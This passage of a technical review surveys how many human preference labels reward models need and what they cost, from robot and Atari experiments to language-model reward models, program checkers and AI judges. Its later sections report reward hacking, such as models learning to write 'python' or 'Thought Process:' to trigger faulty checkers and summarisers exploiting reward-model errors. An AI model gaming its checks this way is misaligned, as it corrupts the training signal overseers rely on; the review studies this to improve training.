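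The recordings helped most in games where the agent rarely finds a reward by itself, such as Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. In Hero, extra labels helped only when the agent also had recordings. In most of the other games the recordings made no significant difference, and in Enduro they hurt performance because the expert played poorly, averaging 641 points. The automatic labels hurt performance in Breakout for a similar reason. The expert never used the best strategy, which is to send the ball through a gap and behind the wall, so the labels favoured weaker play.

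### Learning from unlabelled pairs

Teachers never see most of the stored behaviour, and several methods try to learn from it. SURF (2022) fits a reward model to the real labels, then uses the model's confident predictions as pseudo-labels for unlabelled pairs. An early mistake by the model can become training data that reinforces the mistake.

REED uses unlabelled experience without guessing any preferences. It trains part of the reward network to predict what follows each action, so the network learns how the robot moves. Labels are then needed only to learn which movements the teacher likes.

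Such methods do not always work. Ibarz and colleagues tried a leading method for learning from unlabelled images on their Atari games, but it brought little improvement and made training less stable. Starting from a network already trained on photographs helped slightly in a few games.

VOTP, a 2026 method by Luu and colleagues, bases its pseudo-labels on how similar the clips look, which avoids relying on a reward model trained on only ten labels.

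1. A teacher labels ten pairs.
2. A video model turns every clip, labelled or not, into a list of numbers. The model learned from a large collection of instructional videos of people, so it needs no training on robots.
3. An optimal transport algorithm matches the labelled clips with the unlabelled ones. It gives large weights to similar clips, but every labelled clip has the same total weight to distribute.
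4. VOTP uses the weights to score each unlabelled pair, and discards pairs with scores close to zero.
5. It fits a reward model to the real labels and the remaining pseudo-labels.

Suppose the teacher preferred clip W to clip L, and the unlabelled pair is X and Y. Write m(W, X) for the weight that matches W with X. The score in favour of X is

m(W, X) · m(L, Y) − m(W, Y) · m(L, X).

With one labelled and one unlabelled pair, the four weights add up to 1. If m(W, X) and m(L, Y) are 0.4 and m(W, Y) and m(L, X) are 0.1, the score is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.15. The highest possible score is 0.25, so VOTP records 0.15 / 0.25 = 0.6 and labels X as better. With ten labelled pairs, it adds up the evidence from all of them.

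Luu and colleagues compared methods that started from the same ten labels. A script provided these labels, except on the first dataset in the table, where people did. The last column shows the result when a script labelled all the extra pairs, 10,000 for the walking robots and 50,000 for the robot arm. Scores are averages of five runs, and those for the arm are success percentages.

| Dataset | Ten labels only | SURF | VOTP | Scripted labels for all pairs |
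|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged robot, past attempts | 36.5 | 9.3 | 91.1 | 91.3 |
| One-legged robot, half expert data | 89.1 | 65.5 | 105.7 | 101.9 |
| Two-legged robot, past attempts | 32.4 | 64.9 | 66.3 | 66.9 |
| Two-legged robot, half expert data | 103.4 | 103.2 | 108.1 | 109.6 |
| Open a door | 36.8 | 74.4 | 84.0 | 90.4 |
| Open a drawer | 36.0 | 57.6 | 71.2 | 80.4 |
| Slide a plate | 15.2 | 23.2 | 57.6 | 62.4 |
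| Sweep a puck into a hole | 36.0 | 40.8 | 57.6 | 59.0 |

SURF improved performance on all four arm tasks but worsened the one-legged robot's performance on both datasets, which Luu and colleagues attribute to inaccurate pseudo-labels. VOTP improved every score and came close to the result obtained with thousands of scripted labels.

A method that used only real labels needed about 50 to 100 of them to match training on the true reward for the walking robots, and about 1,000 for the arm. VOTP needed fewer labels than the other methods on all but one of the datasets tested.

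Luu and colleagues also taught a real robot arm, using five human labels for lifting a toy banana and ten for opening a drawer. The arm lifted the banana in eight out of ten attempts and opened the drawer in seven out of ten, compared with five out of ten on both tasks with the human labels alone. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance. The arm also learned from 50 recorded attempts per task, which a person had steered by keyboard, so the labels were a small part of the human work.

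### Reusing labels from other tasks

VOTP still needs labels for each new task. In *PrefO2O*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) transfer labels from earlier tasks and collect no human labels for the new one. They assume that related tasks share some preferences, such as for direct approaches and smooth movements.

1. People label 100 pairs on each of two or three source tasks.
2. A network encodes each clip as a list of numbers, and a reward model learns to score these codes.
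3. A second network compresses the difference between the two codes in a pair. Its training makes pairs from different tasks look alike but preserves the information about which clip won.
4. On the new task, the agent starts with the first network and the reward model. The system matches its new pairs with the old labelled pairs by optimal transport and copies the labels across.
5. The reward model learns from the copied labels, and PEBBLE trains the agent.

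Each copied label is weighted by its reliability, which is the share of matched old pairs that support the label, multiplied by exp(−D), where D measures how unfamiliar the new pair is. D is 1 for a pair as familiar as the average old one. If 80% of the matched pairs support the label, a pair with D = 1 has a weight of 0.8 × 0.37, or about 0.29, and a pair with D = 2 has a weight of about 0.11.

Wang and colleagues tested this on simulated robot arms and a walking robot, with five runs per experiment. Agents trained without labels for the new task did as well as or better than agents trained on scripted labels for it. When the old labels came from a different robot arm, success rates fell by 5 to 15 percentage points. Labels from a single source task were often nearly as useful as labels from three, depending on how similar the tasks were. A real arm, controlled by policies trained in simulation,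 stacked cubes in seven of ten attempts and moved an object into a container in six.

The experiments do not fully support the claim in the paper's summary that the method equals or outperforms training with real human feedback. The strongest competitor that learned from comparisons used scripted labels. Only one competitor had human labels for the new task, and it received 100 although it was originally designed for about 10,000 labels from ten earlier tasks. A fairer test would give PEBBLE 100 human labels on the new task. The labels for the source tasks came from students and staff who had worked with robot arms, so it is unknown whether a crowd's labels would transfer as well. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when good performance depends on a quality that none of the earlier tasks involved.

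### Whether the savings carry over to people

Savings from exploration and demonstrations seem likely to carry over from scripted teachers to people, because these methods change what the clips show without requiring more accurate answers. People may benefit more than a script, since they find clearly different clips easier to judge. This remains a guess. Ibarz and colleagues used human labels only together with demonstrations, so they could not measure how many human labels the demonstrations saved.

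Query selection is riskier, because the pairs a reward model is least certain about may also be the hardest for people to judge. Lee and colleagues found that disagreement and entropy sampling drew more ties from the Equal teacher than other methods did, which means they selected more close pairs. In tests by Kadokawa and colleagues, people often could not decide on close pairs, and they answered up to a fifth of the rest incorrectly. In the running experiment by Li and colleagues, concentrating labeling errors on the least certain pairs reduced the score from 309 to 2.

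An easy comparison can provide more information than a hard one if the teacher makes fewer mistakes on it. When the reward model rates both clips as equally likely to win, an answer provides 1 bit of information if the teacher never errs, but only 0.28 bits if the teacher is wrong 20% of the time. An easy pair on which the model is already 90% sure provides 0.47 bits if the teacher makes no mistakes. The uncertain pair is therefore the better choice only if the teacher errs on fewer than about 12% of such pairs.

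There is also evidence that the problem is manageable. In the experiments by Lee and colleagues, uncertain pairs produced better agents despite the extra ties. Yuan and colleagues got their 20-point gain on the one-legged robot by using disagreement sampling with real crowd labels. Entropy sampling gained almost nothing there, perhaps because it picked more pairs that people could not tell apart, but three runs on one dataset cannot establish this. Human difficulty in telling pairs apart also cannot explain why disagreement sampling failed for Christiano and colleagues, because they tested it with scripted labels. None of these teams compared chosen and random pairs under both human and scripted teachers, which would show how much of the reduction in labels remains when people do the labeling.

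Pseudo-labels carry a different risk, because they multiply human mistakes. If one of VOTP's ten human labels is wrong, so is a tenth of the evidence behind thousands of pseudo-labels. The resulting errors share a source, so they do not average out as independent errors would. VOTP still scored 91.1 on the one-legged robot's past attempts with ten human labels.

For short clips, these methods save little money. At 1.2 cents a label, reducing 1,000 labels to ten saves about $12, less than the cost of an engineer's time to set up a video model. The methods are worth more when each label is expensive, such as when it requires an expert, a long video or a run on a real robot.

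## How many human labels language-model reward models use, and at what price

Developers have trained reward models for written answers on from about 65,000 to more than a million human comparisons. In 2025 one team estimated that a carefully checked comparison costs 10 to 70 cents, roughly 8 to 60 times the 1.2 cents for comparing a pair of short game clips.

### What changes when the behaviour is text

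A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The two "segments" in a comparison are usually complete answers to the same prompt, and the reward model gives each answer a single score. The Bradley–Terry formula then applies to these scores in the same way as it does for robots.

For most prompts, nobody can write the reward by hand. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of a book on training language models with human feedback, Lambert gives this as the reason for collecting comparisons. A program can check some outputs, such as a mathematical answer with a known result or a poem in which every sentence must start with the letter g, but no such check exists for good advice or a clear explanation.

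Reading also takes longer than watching a clip. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), people compared summaries of Reddit posts. A typical post has 336 tokens and each summary has 35, so a post and two summaries come to about 300 words, which take 76 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. The 64,832 comparisons took "thousands of labeler hours". If that means at least 2,000 hours, each comparison took at least 111 seconds on average, about 30 times as long as an Atari comparison.

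A chatbot's reward model must also cover many kinds of task. In one large collection, 40% of the prompts are requests for information, 33% concern programming, 11% are requests for advice and 7.5% are mathematical. The goals can also conflict. For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of language models, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The safety model picked the more helpful answer in only 56% of test pairs, compared with 63% for the helpfulness model.

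The reward model starts as a copy of a trained language model, with a new final layer that outputs a number. This makes learning from text easier because the model can already process language, whereas the Atari reward models had to learn from scratch what a ball looks like.

### From 65,000 comparisons to 1.4 million

OpenAI's summarisation project showed that tens of thousands of comparisons were enough for one narrow task. People preferred the summaries of a model trained on them to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries.

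OpenAI then moved to general instructions with InstructGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) lists 33,207 training prompts for the reward model, and workers ranked four to nine answers to each. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine, so the total is between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs. Some of these pairs are redundant, because a worker who ranks A above B and B above C has already ranked A above C. A ranking of nine answers therefore carries at most log₂(9!), or 18.5 bits, about half of what 36 independent choices could carry.

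Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for Llama 2. Annotators wrote a prompt, chose between two answers and marked how much better their choice was. Meta collected the comparisons in weekly batches. Before each new round of training, it collected comparisons of the latest model's answers, because a reward model for text, like the one for Pong, needs labels of current behaviour.

### Prices and volumes in 2025 and 2026

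Companies rarely publish what they pay. According to Lambert, using human preference data well costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and a contract of about $500,000 is on the smaller side. The vendor might deliver the data in weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer will probably discard more of the early batches than of the later ones. Lambert also notes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

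*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports an estimated price of $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison. Fewer than 20 trained annotators worked over about nine months, spending 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each pair and producing 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week. They could use search engines and language models to check facts or run code, but had to make the final judgement themselves.

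At that pace, 39 weeks yield 78,000 to 117,000 annotations. Liu and colleagues write elsewhere that "fewer than 500K" pairs went through full human verification. That is a loose upper bound, since 500,000 pairs would have taken more than three years. The real number was probably near 100,000, at a total cost between $8,000 and $82,000. Some of the researchers also annotated pairs without pay, which lowers the apparent cost.

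Language models then extended these judgements to a training set of 26 million pairs. In a test on an earlier version of the data, adding 12 million unchecked pairs from public sources brought almost no improvement. About 290,000 checked pairs were enough for a reward model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Programs had done most of the checking, so the 290,000 is not a count of human labels.

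Liu and colleagues also tested how much help annotators need. They started from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0 and added pairs that people had checked in one of three ways. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose by 0.4 points. Giving them notes on what a good answer to that prompt required raised the gain to 1.1 points. The full procedure, with search engines and other tools, raised it to 3.2 points, so cheap, hurried labels can be poor value.

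Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, tried to reduce the need for human labels by first training their reward model, POLAR, to tell whether two texts were written by the same language model. This stage used texts by 184 models and required no human judgement. Company staff then ranked three answers to each of 150,000 prompts, and POLAR learned from each ranking that the second-best answer is closer to the best than the worst one is.

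POLAR saves less than it appears to. Dou and colleagues compare their 150,000 examples with 40 million for an earlier reward model, Skywork-Reward-8B, but their appendix gives that model's training set as 80,000 pairs. The first stage of POLAR's training also used 912 GPUs for 175 hours, or about 160,000 GPU-hours. Even at $1 an hour, this would cost about $160,000, more than the $105,000 for 150,000 labels at $0.70 each. Training a chatbot with POLAR also requires a good reference answer for every prompt.

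### How often people agree

Stiennon and colleagues hired workers through a freelancing platform and two labelling companies, trained them, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. On one set of summaries, the workers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. For this task, the trained workers were about as good at judging summaries as the researchers who had written the criteria.

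Across the training data, two workers agreed on 72% of pairs. If all disagreement came from independent mistakes, each person would be wrong 17% of the time. If a researcher was wrong equally often, the majority of three workers should agree with that researcher on 78% of pairs, and Stiennon and colleagues observed 77%. They still mostly bought one label per pair so they could cover more pairs, which is the cheaper choice at this error rate. The match between the predicted and observed agreement does not prove that the disagreement came from independent mistakes, and Stiennon and colleagues attribute much of it to difficult and subjective comparisons.

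The summary reward model became less accurate without the labels that workers had marked as less certain, and leaving out workers who often disagreed with the researchers did not improve it. Checking brought a large benefit in Liu and colleagues' work, possibly because they started from different material. The summary labels came from trained people doing one task, whereas Liu and colleagues' unchecked pairs came from more than 40 public sources with different standards.

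### Learning how strong a preference is

Fewer comparisons would be needed if each one also recorded how strong the preference was. If someone strongly prefers A to C and slightly prefers A to B, then B is probably better than C, and there is no need to ask them to compare the two. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) estimates preference strength from signals such as response time, since people tend to answer faster when the choice is clear.

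1. The method groups the comparisons by worker, because some people are always quicker than others.
2. Within a group, it sorts the comparisons from the fastest answer to the slowest and uses only this order, not the times themselves.
3. It adds an imaginary comparison with a strength of zero at the end of the list.
4. It trains the reward model to make the observed order likely. The strength of each comparison is the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one.

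Suppose a worker chooses A over B in 1.2 seconds and C over D in 2.3 seconds, and the reward model predicts strengths of 1.7 and 0.5. The probability of the observed order is the chance that the first comparison comes top, times the chance that the second beats the zero:

e^1.7 / (e^1.7 + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) = 0.67 × 0.62 = 0.42.

If the model reversed the strengths, the probability would be only 0.17, so training pushes it towards the larger gap for the quicker answer. The Bradley–Terry model would rate both versions equally, because the same answers win in each. When the group contains only one comparison, the two methods are identical.

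In experiments with simulated choices and response times, ResponseRank matched the ordinary method with 61% to 83% of the data. Real response times did not work when Kaufmann and colleagues tested them on MultiPref, a public dataset with 5,323 prompts and 10,461 distinct responses. Four workers from a pool of 227 with differing expertise judged each comparison. They also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which probably obscured how long the choice itself took.

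A different signal from the same dataset, how far the four workers agreed, did improve the reward model. When Kaufmann and colleagues sorted comparisons by this agreement, the model scored 3 points higher on RewardBench 2 and matched the ordinary method with about 30% fewer comparisons. This saves money for a project that already pays for four judgements per pair, but it may cost more for one that buys single judgements, since 70 comparisons with four judgements each require 280 judgements instead of 100. Because the signal pools all four workers, the gain doesn't show whether an expert's label is worth more than a crowdworker's.

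Asking people directly how strongly they prefer an answer helped less, with a gain of 0.6 points that could be due to chance. Meta used such ratings for Llama 2 by requiring a wider gap between the two answers' scores when annotators had marked a clear preference. The wider gap improved the helpfulness model mainly on pairs that were already easy to tell apart.

### Where the learning curves flatten

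Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Each doubling of the data added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy, and each doubling of the model's size added about 1.8. Accuracy kept rising throughout this range, but each gain from more data took twice as many new comparisons as the one before, and going from 8,000 to 64,000 added only about 3.3 points. With all the data, a model of 6.7 billion parameters came close to the accuracy of a single person.

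Meta saw no plateau either, even with its much larger dataset. Accuracy depended mostly on how different the two answers were. The table shows each Llama 2 reward model's accuracy on its own kind of test.

| Annotator's rating of the chosen answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
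| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The models did little better than chance on the closest pairs, but annotators also agree less on such pairs. A flat curve may therefore reflect noisy test labels rather than a reward model that has stopped improving.

Whether more data helps also depends on the kind of preference being learned. *WorldPM* (2025) trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million comparisons from public forums. With more data, the models got steadily better at spotting deceptive answers, and the larger ones improved on tests with definite right answers. Scores on tests of subjective preference showed no trend. This may be because people who disagree about style give the model contradictory examples, in which case more of the same data would not help.

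Newer curves are based partly on labels from automatic teachers. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) covers 600 to 300,000 comparisons, but a larger reward model supplied all the labels. Each prompt had 300 pairs of answers, so the smallest set contained two prompts. A project buying human labels would normally spread them over far more prompts.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, report that collecting labels during training reduced the number needed tenfold. Their system updates the language model and the reward model as choices come in, and explores the answers expected to be most informative. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched ordinary offline training on 200,000. By extrapolation, they expect a million labels to match offline training on a billion. They do not specify in the abstract whether people or a program made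 the choices, so the reduction may not apply to labels from paid workers.

### Why accuracy may not predict the trained model's quality

Language models can exploit a reward model's errors, as the Atari agents did. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of summarisers to optimise the reward model's score, each more strongly than the last. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, until the reward model tended to prefer the summaries that people liked less. Measuring the reward model's accuracy on ordinary summaries did not reveal this problem.

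Liu and colleagues trained the same chatbot with each of several reward models. The table shows each reward model's accuracy on RewardBench (the predecessor of RewardBench 2), its average score over seven benchmarks, and the trained chatbot's average score on four tests, which was 33.2 before this training.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Seven benchmarks | Trained chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork, 8 billion parameters | 93.1 | 69.1 | 31.6 |
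| Earlier Skywork, 27 billion | 94.3 | 71.2 | 34.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 4 billion | 93.4 | 77.8 | 38.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8 billion | 96.4 | 85.8 | 40.9 |

The first and third reward models are almost equally accurate on RewardBench, yet one made the chatbot worse and the other made it clearly better. The average over seven benchmarks ranks all four models correctly, so a broad set of tests is a better guide than any single one, although four models are a small sample.

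Dou and colleagues found a similar gap. Without its first training stage, POLAR still predicted human preferences competitively, but a chatbot trained with it averaged 60.8 on 20 benchmarks instead of 63.2. Both versions of POLAR had learned from the same human labels. A learning curve that measures only accuracy can therefore leave out much of what a project is paying for.

### A budget for 100,000 comparisons

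A project that wants 100,000 usable comparisons, about as many as people probably checked for Skywork-Reward-V2, needs annotators to judge about 111,000 pairs if they can't decide on 10% of them. Judging one pair in ten a second time, to monitor agreement, brings the total to about 122,000 judgements.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Price per judgement | $0.10 | $0.70 |
| Total for labels | $12,200 | $85,600 |
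| Time per judgement | 10 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Hours of work | 340 | 10,200 |

The high price of $0.70 per comparison may be too low for the slowest pairs, which take five minutes each, because it works out to $8.40 an hour. At $12 an hour, each of these comparisons would cost $1, and 122,000 of them would cost $122,000. Collecting that many at the pace reported in Skywork-Reward-V2 would take 41 to 61 weeks, so a project that needs them sooner has to hire more people or use a vendor. A $500,000 vendor contract would have to deliver more than 700,000 comparisons to match even the $0.70 price.

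If the trend for summaries held at this size, another 100,000 comparisons would cost $12,200 to $85,600 and add about one percentage point of accuracy. The project might do better to buy the first 20,000, train a chatbot on them, and have people compare its answers with the old ones before ordering the rest.

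## Program checks and AI judges as replacements for human labels

A program can check a mathematical answer for almost nothing, and a language model can compare two written answers for about a cent. The same comparison by a person cost 30 cents in one 2023 experiment, and a more general estimate is one to ten dollars or more. Programs and language models both make errors, which tend to repeat. A tired worker's mistake affects one pair of answers, but a program that accepts a wrong answer will accept it every time, and a model in training can learn to produce it.

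### Rewards from a program check

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program marks a language model's answers as right or wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of this marking and its errors, and reports that most open reasoning models now rely on this training. The training repeats three steps.

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
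2. The program gives each answer 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. In mathematics, it compares the final result with an answer key. For code, it runs unit tests, which each check one expected behaviour. For formal proofs, a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step.
3. The training algorithm makes answers with above-average marks more likely and the others less likely.

GRPO, a common algorithm, takes each answer's mark, subtracts the average mark for the group of answers to the same prompt, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers pass, with a pass marked 1 and a fail 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct answer gets a value of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

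A program check is the closest thing in language model training to a scripted teacher, except that the model trains on the check directly, without comparisons or a reward model.

A check can also produce comparisons. One method Lambert describes pairs a correct answer with an incorrect one. Another prompts a model twice, once with a constraint, such as a required first letter for each sentence, and once without, then records the answer that follows the constraint as the better one.

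### What a check costs and what it misses

Most of the cost comes from preparing an answer key or tests for every problem. Even published answer keys and tests contain mistakes. In studies that Gupta and Joshi review, 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, were wrong, and 62% of a sample of database questions had labeling errors. Language models can write tests, but in one audit 61.9% of the tests they wrote as repairs rejected the correct program. An automated repair procedure from the same audit fixed 9 of 11 faulty coding tasks for $3.60, or 40 cents per repaired task.

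Programs that compare answers with a key mostly err by rejecting correct answers. They may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of equivalent answers.

Unit tests more often accept wrong programs. When researchers gave HumanEval 80 times as many tests, measured pass rates fell by up to 29%. For 28.5% of the sampled tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an automated attacker found an incorrect fix that passed the tests.

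Even a proof checker guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem. An audit of five Lean benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove.

### Random errors and exploitable errors

Suppose a check accepts a share p of wrong answers and rejects a share q of right ones, at random. The difference in average reward between right and wrong answers then shrinks from 1 to

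1 − p − q.

Wrongly accepting or rejecting answers shrinks the difference in average reward between right and wrong answers. The fraction that remains is one minus the sum of the two error rates. If both rates equal e, this is 1 − 2e, the factor by which random slips weaken comparisons. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, which leaves 90% of the difference. A language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, which leaves 50%.

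Models can often learn even when many of their training marks are randomly wrong. In one experiment, researchers reversed the marks on 40% of the questions, and the model's score on a set of 500 problems still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% when all the marks were correct. But another model collapsed when they reversed 30% of the marks.

Checker errors are more dangerous when a model can learn to trigger them. In an arithmetic experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers that contained the word "python". The model trained with it had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. A trigger that worked only half the time did not cause a similar drop, because using it yielded less reward than answering correctly.

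The training record may not reveal this kind of failure, since the reward keeps rising. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that the information available during training is in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers. They propose a correction that uses separate audits to check whether answers are right. In their experiments, the correction reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers, although the audits covered only part of the output.

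### Rubrics for tasks without an answer key

Advice, explanations and most other writing have no answer key, so developers increasingly write a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt, and have a language model score answers on each criterion. Lambert's *Lecture 7* gives the example of planning a museum exhibition. One criterion is that the answer lists exactly five artefacts, which is almost as easy to check as arithmetic, and another is that its language stimulates curiosity.

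A rubric can fail because the judge misapplies it or because it leaves something out. In a medical experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, a weak judge gave the model credit for more criteria as training went on, and the share of these new credits that were wrong rose from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend. Yet other judges who compared the answers without the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts, so the rubric had probably left out much of what makes an answer good.

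### How an AI judge labels a pair

An AI judge can also compare two whole answers, as a paid worker would. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) tested this with PaLM 2, a Google language model.

1. The prompt describes the task, shows the two answers and asks the judge to explain which is better.
2. A second prompt adds the explanation and asks for a choice between "1" and "2".
3. The system reads the probabilities that the judge assigns to "1" and "2" and rescales them to add up to 1.
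4. It repeats the process with the answers in the opposite order and averages the results.

If the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.9 when A comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the label is the average, 0.7. The reward model can train on this value directly, with y = 0.7 in the cross-entropy loss. Swapping the order matters because the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position in both orders on 18% of pairs, and the smallest did so on 56%.

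Human evaluators preferred summaries from a model trained on AI labels to those of the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a model trained on human labels. When they compared the two trained models directly, they preferred each equally often. On a harmless dialogue task, they rated 88% of answers from the AI-labelled model as harmless, 76% from the human-labelled model and 64% from the starting model.

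Lee and colleagues also had the judge score each answer from 1 to 10 during training, which removes the need for a reward model. With a small judge, evaluators preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those produced using a reward model trained on the same judge's comparisons. However, the judge must score every answer the model writes during training, which offsets part of the saving.

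### Price and agreement with people

For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a pool of 13 AI judges from different OpenAI models and prompts so that researchers could test training methods cheaply. They also paid crowdworkers a median of $21 an hour to compare 10,000 pairs of answers. The rate was 30 cents per comparison, which implies that each took about 51 seconds.

| Source | Human label | AI label | Judge's agreement with people | Agreement between people |
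|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, summaries | Not stated here | Less than a tenth of the human price | 78% | 73% to 77% |
| Dubois and colleagues, general instructions | $0.30 | $0.012 | 65% | 66% |
| Lambert, general estimate | $1 to $10 or more | Under $0.01 | Not given | Not given |

An AI label in AlpacaFarm cost 1.2 cents, the same as one human vote on a short game clip. The large savings are therefore in labeling text, which takes people much longer to judge.

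The agreement figures for summaries overstate how well the AI judge compares with people, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human annotator had been highly confident, whereas the figure for people comes from the whole dataset. On dialogue, where they applied no such filter, the judge with its best prompts agreed with people on 69% of pairs for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness. Dubois and colleagues made a fairer comparison by measuring both the judges and a further crowdworker against the majority vote of three people.

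These judges date from 2023. Lambert notes that the cost of human labour is roughly flat while models of the same performance keep getting cheaper, so the price gap has probably widened since then.

### Noise and shared bias

Lambert quotes a rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels are consistent but biased. AlpacaFarm's measurements partly support this. A single human answer differed from the majority of three other human answers 35% of the time, compared with 10% when all the answers came from GPT-4. When Dubois and colleagues compared the majority of four human answers with the majority of four GPT-4 answers, one of their best GPT-4 judges still differed from people on about a third of pairs, partly because the human majority was still noisy.

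They then trained chatbots on each kind of label, and had people compare the results with an OpenAI model.

| Training labels | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| Pool of 13 judges, a quarter of labels reversed | 43% |
| One GPT-4 judge | 50% |
| Crowdworkers | 55% |

Dubois and colleagues deliberately reversed labels to imitate human inconsistency. Human labels produced the best chatbot although they were much noisier than GPT-4's, which suggests that GPT-4's bias did more harm than the noise in the human labels. However, the five-point lead is only about twice its standard error, and crowdworkers also did the scoring, so the chatbot trained on crowd labels was trained on the preferences of the kind of people who evaluated it.

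The pool was more useful for choosing between training methods. Its ranking of eleven models had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking.

Comparing an AI judge's labels with human labels cannot reveal a bias that both share. In AlpacaFarm, people chose the longer answer 62% of the time, and AI judges did so 64% of the time. Training on either kind of label made answers longer. When Lee and colleagues corrected for length, the win rate of the trained models' summaries over the starting model's fell from 71% to 59% with AI labels and from 73% to 61% with human labels.

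Adding more judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models provided only about two independent votes' worth of information. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors all have correlation c are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) · c)

independent ones. Nine judges worth two votes implies a correlation of 0.44, and at that level even an unlimited number would be worth only 2.3.

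Some AI judges also have weaknesses that people don't share. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the judge accepted the phrase "Thought Process:" as a correct answer, which paid workers would have rejected without instructions. That phrase came to make up 94% of the trained model's outputs.

### RLTHF: people label only the doubtful pairs

Adding AI labels to human ones does not necessarily improve a reward model. When Lee and colleagues trained on both, the summariser beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that chance could explain. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) instead works in rounds, using people only where the AI judge has probably made a mistake.

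1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labels every pair from a short description of the task.
2. The system fits a reward model to the labels. For each pair, it subtracts the reward of the rejected answer from the reward of the chosen one.
3. It sorts the pairs by this difference. A large positive value means that the label fits the general pattern, and a value near or below zero means that the label may be wrong.
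4. It reverses the labels with the most negative values and sends the next group to people.
5. It fits a new reward model to the human labels, each counted four times, and the AI labels that look reliable. Then it returns to step 2.

RIME uses similar reasoning to filter wrong labels, but it discards the doubtful ones instead of asking a person.

Xu and colleagues ran these rounds on a quarter of each dataset, then used the final reward model to label the rest. People labeled about 9,700 of the 161,000 dialogue pairs in HH-RLHF (6%) and about 6,500 of the 93,000 pairs in a summary dataset (7%). Accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6% on the dialogues, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on the summaries. In a similar experiment without human labels, accuracy was about 75% after five rounds.

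They also trained chatbots on each set of labels. The table shows how often another AI judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred these chatbots to the starting model.

| Labels | Dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6% or 7% human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

At AlpacaFarm's prices, having an AI label every pair and humans label 6% of them would cost 3 cents per pair (1.2 + 0.06 × 30), a tenth of the price of full human labelling.

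That saving may be overstated, because the experiment collected no new human labels. Xu and colleagues took the labels from existing datasets and altered them. They trained a reward model on all the human labels, then reversed those that conflicted with its predictions (25% for the dialogues and 20% for the summaries). They treated the resulting labels as correct in every test. Such labels follow patterns that a reward model can learn, so a method based on finding departures from those patterns should find GPT-4o's mistakes more easily than it would with real workers' answers. Reversing the labels did improve the chatbots trained on them, but a test with new annotators would be more convincing.

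### PrefCLM: a crowd of language models for robots

*PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) has language models write scoring programs for robot control instead of judging each pair of segments. Ten copies of GPT-4o receive a task description and an outline of the simulator's code, and each writes a program that scores a whole segment. Once the programs are written, further labels are nearly free, as with any scripted teacher. In an optional step, an expert labels 15 pairs, and the system drops the programs that disagree too much with the expert.

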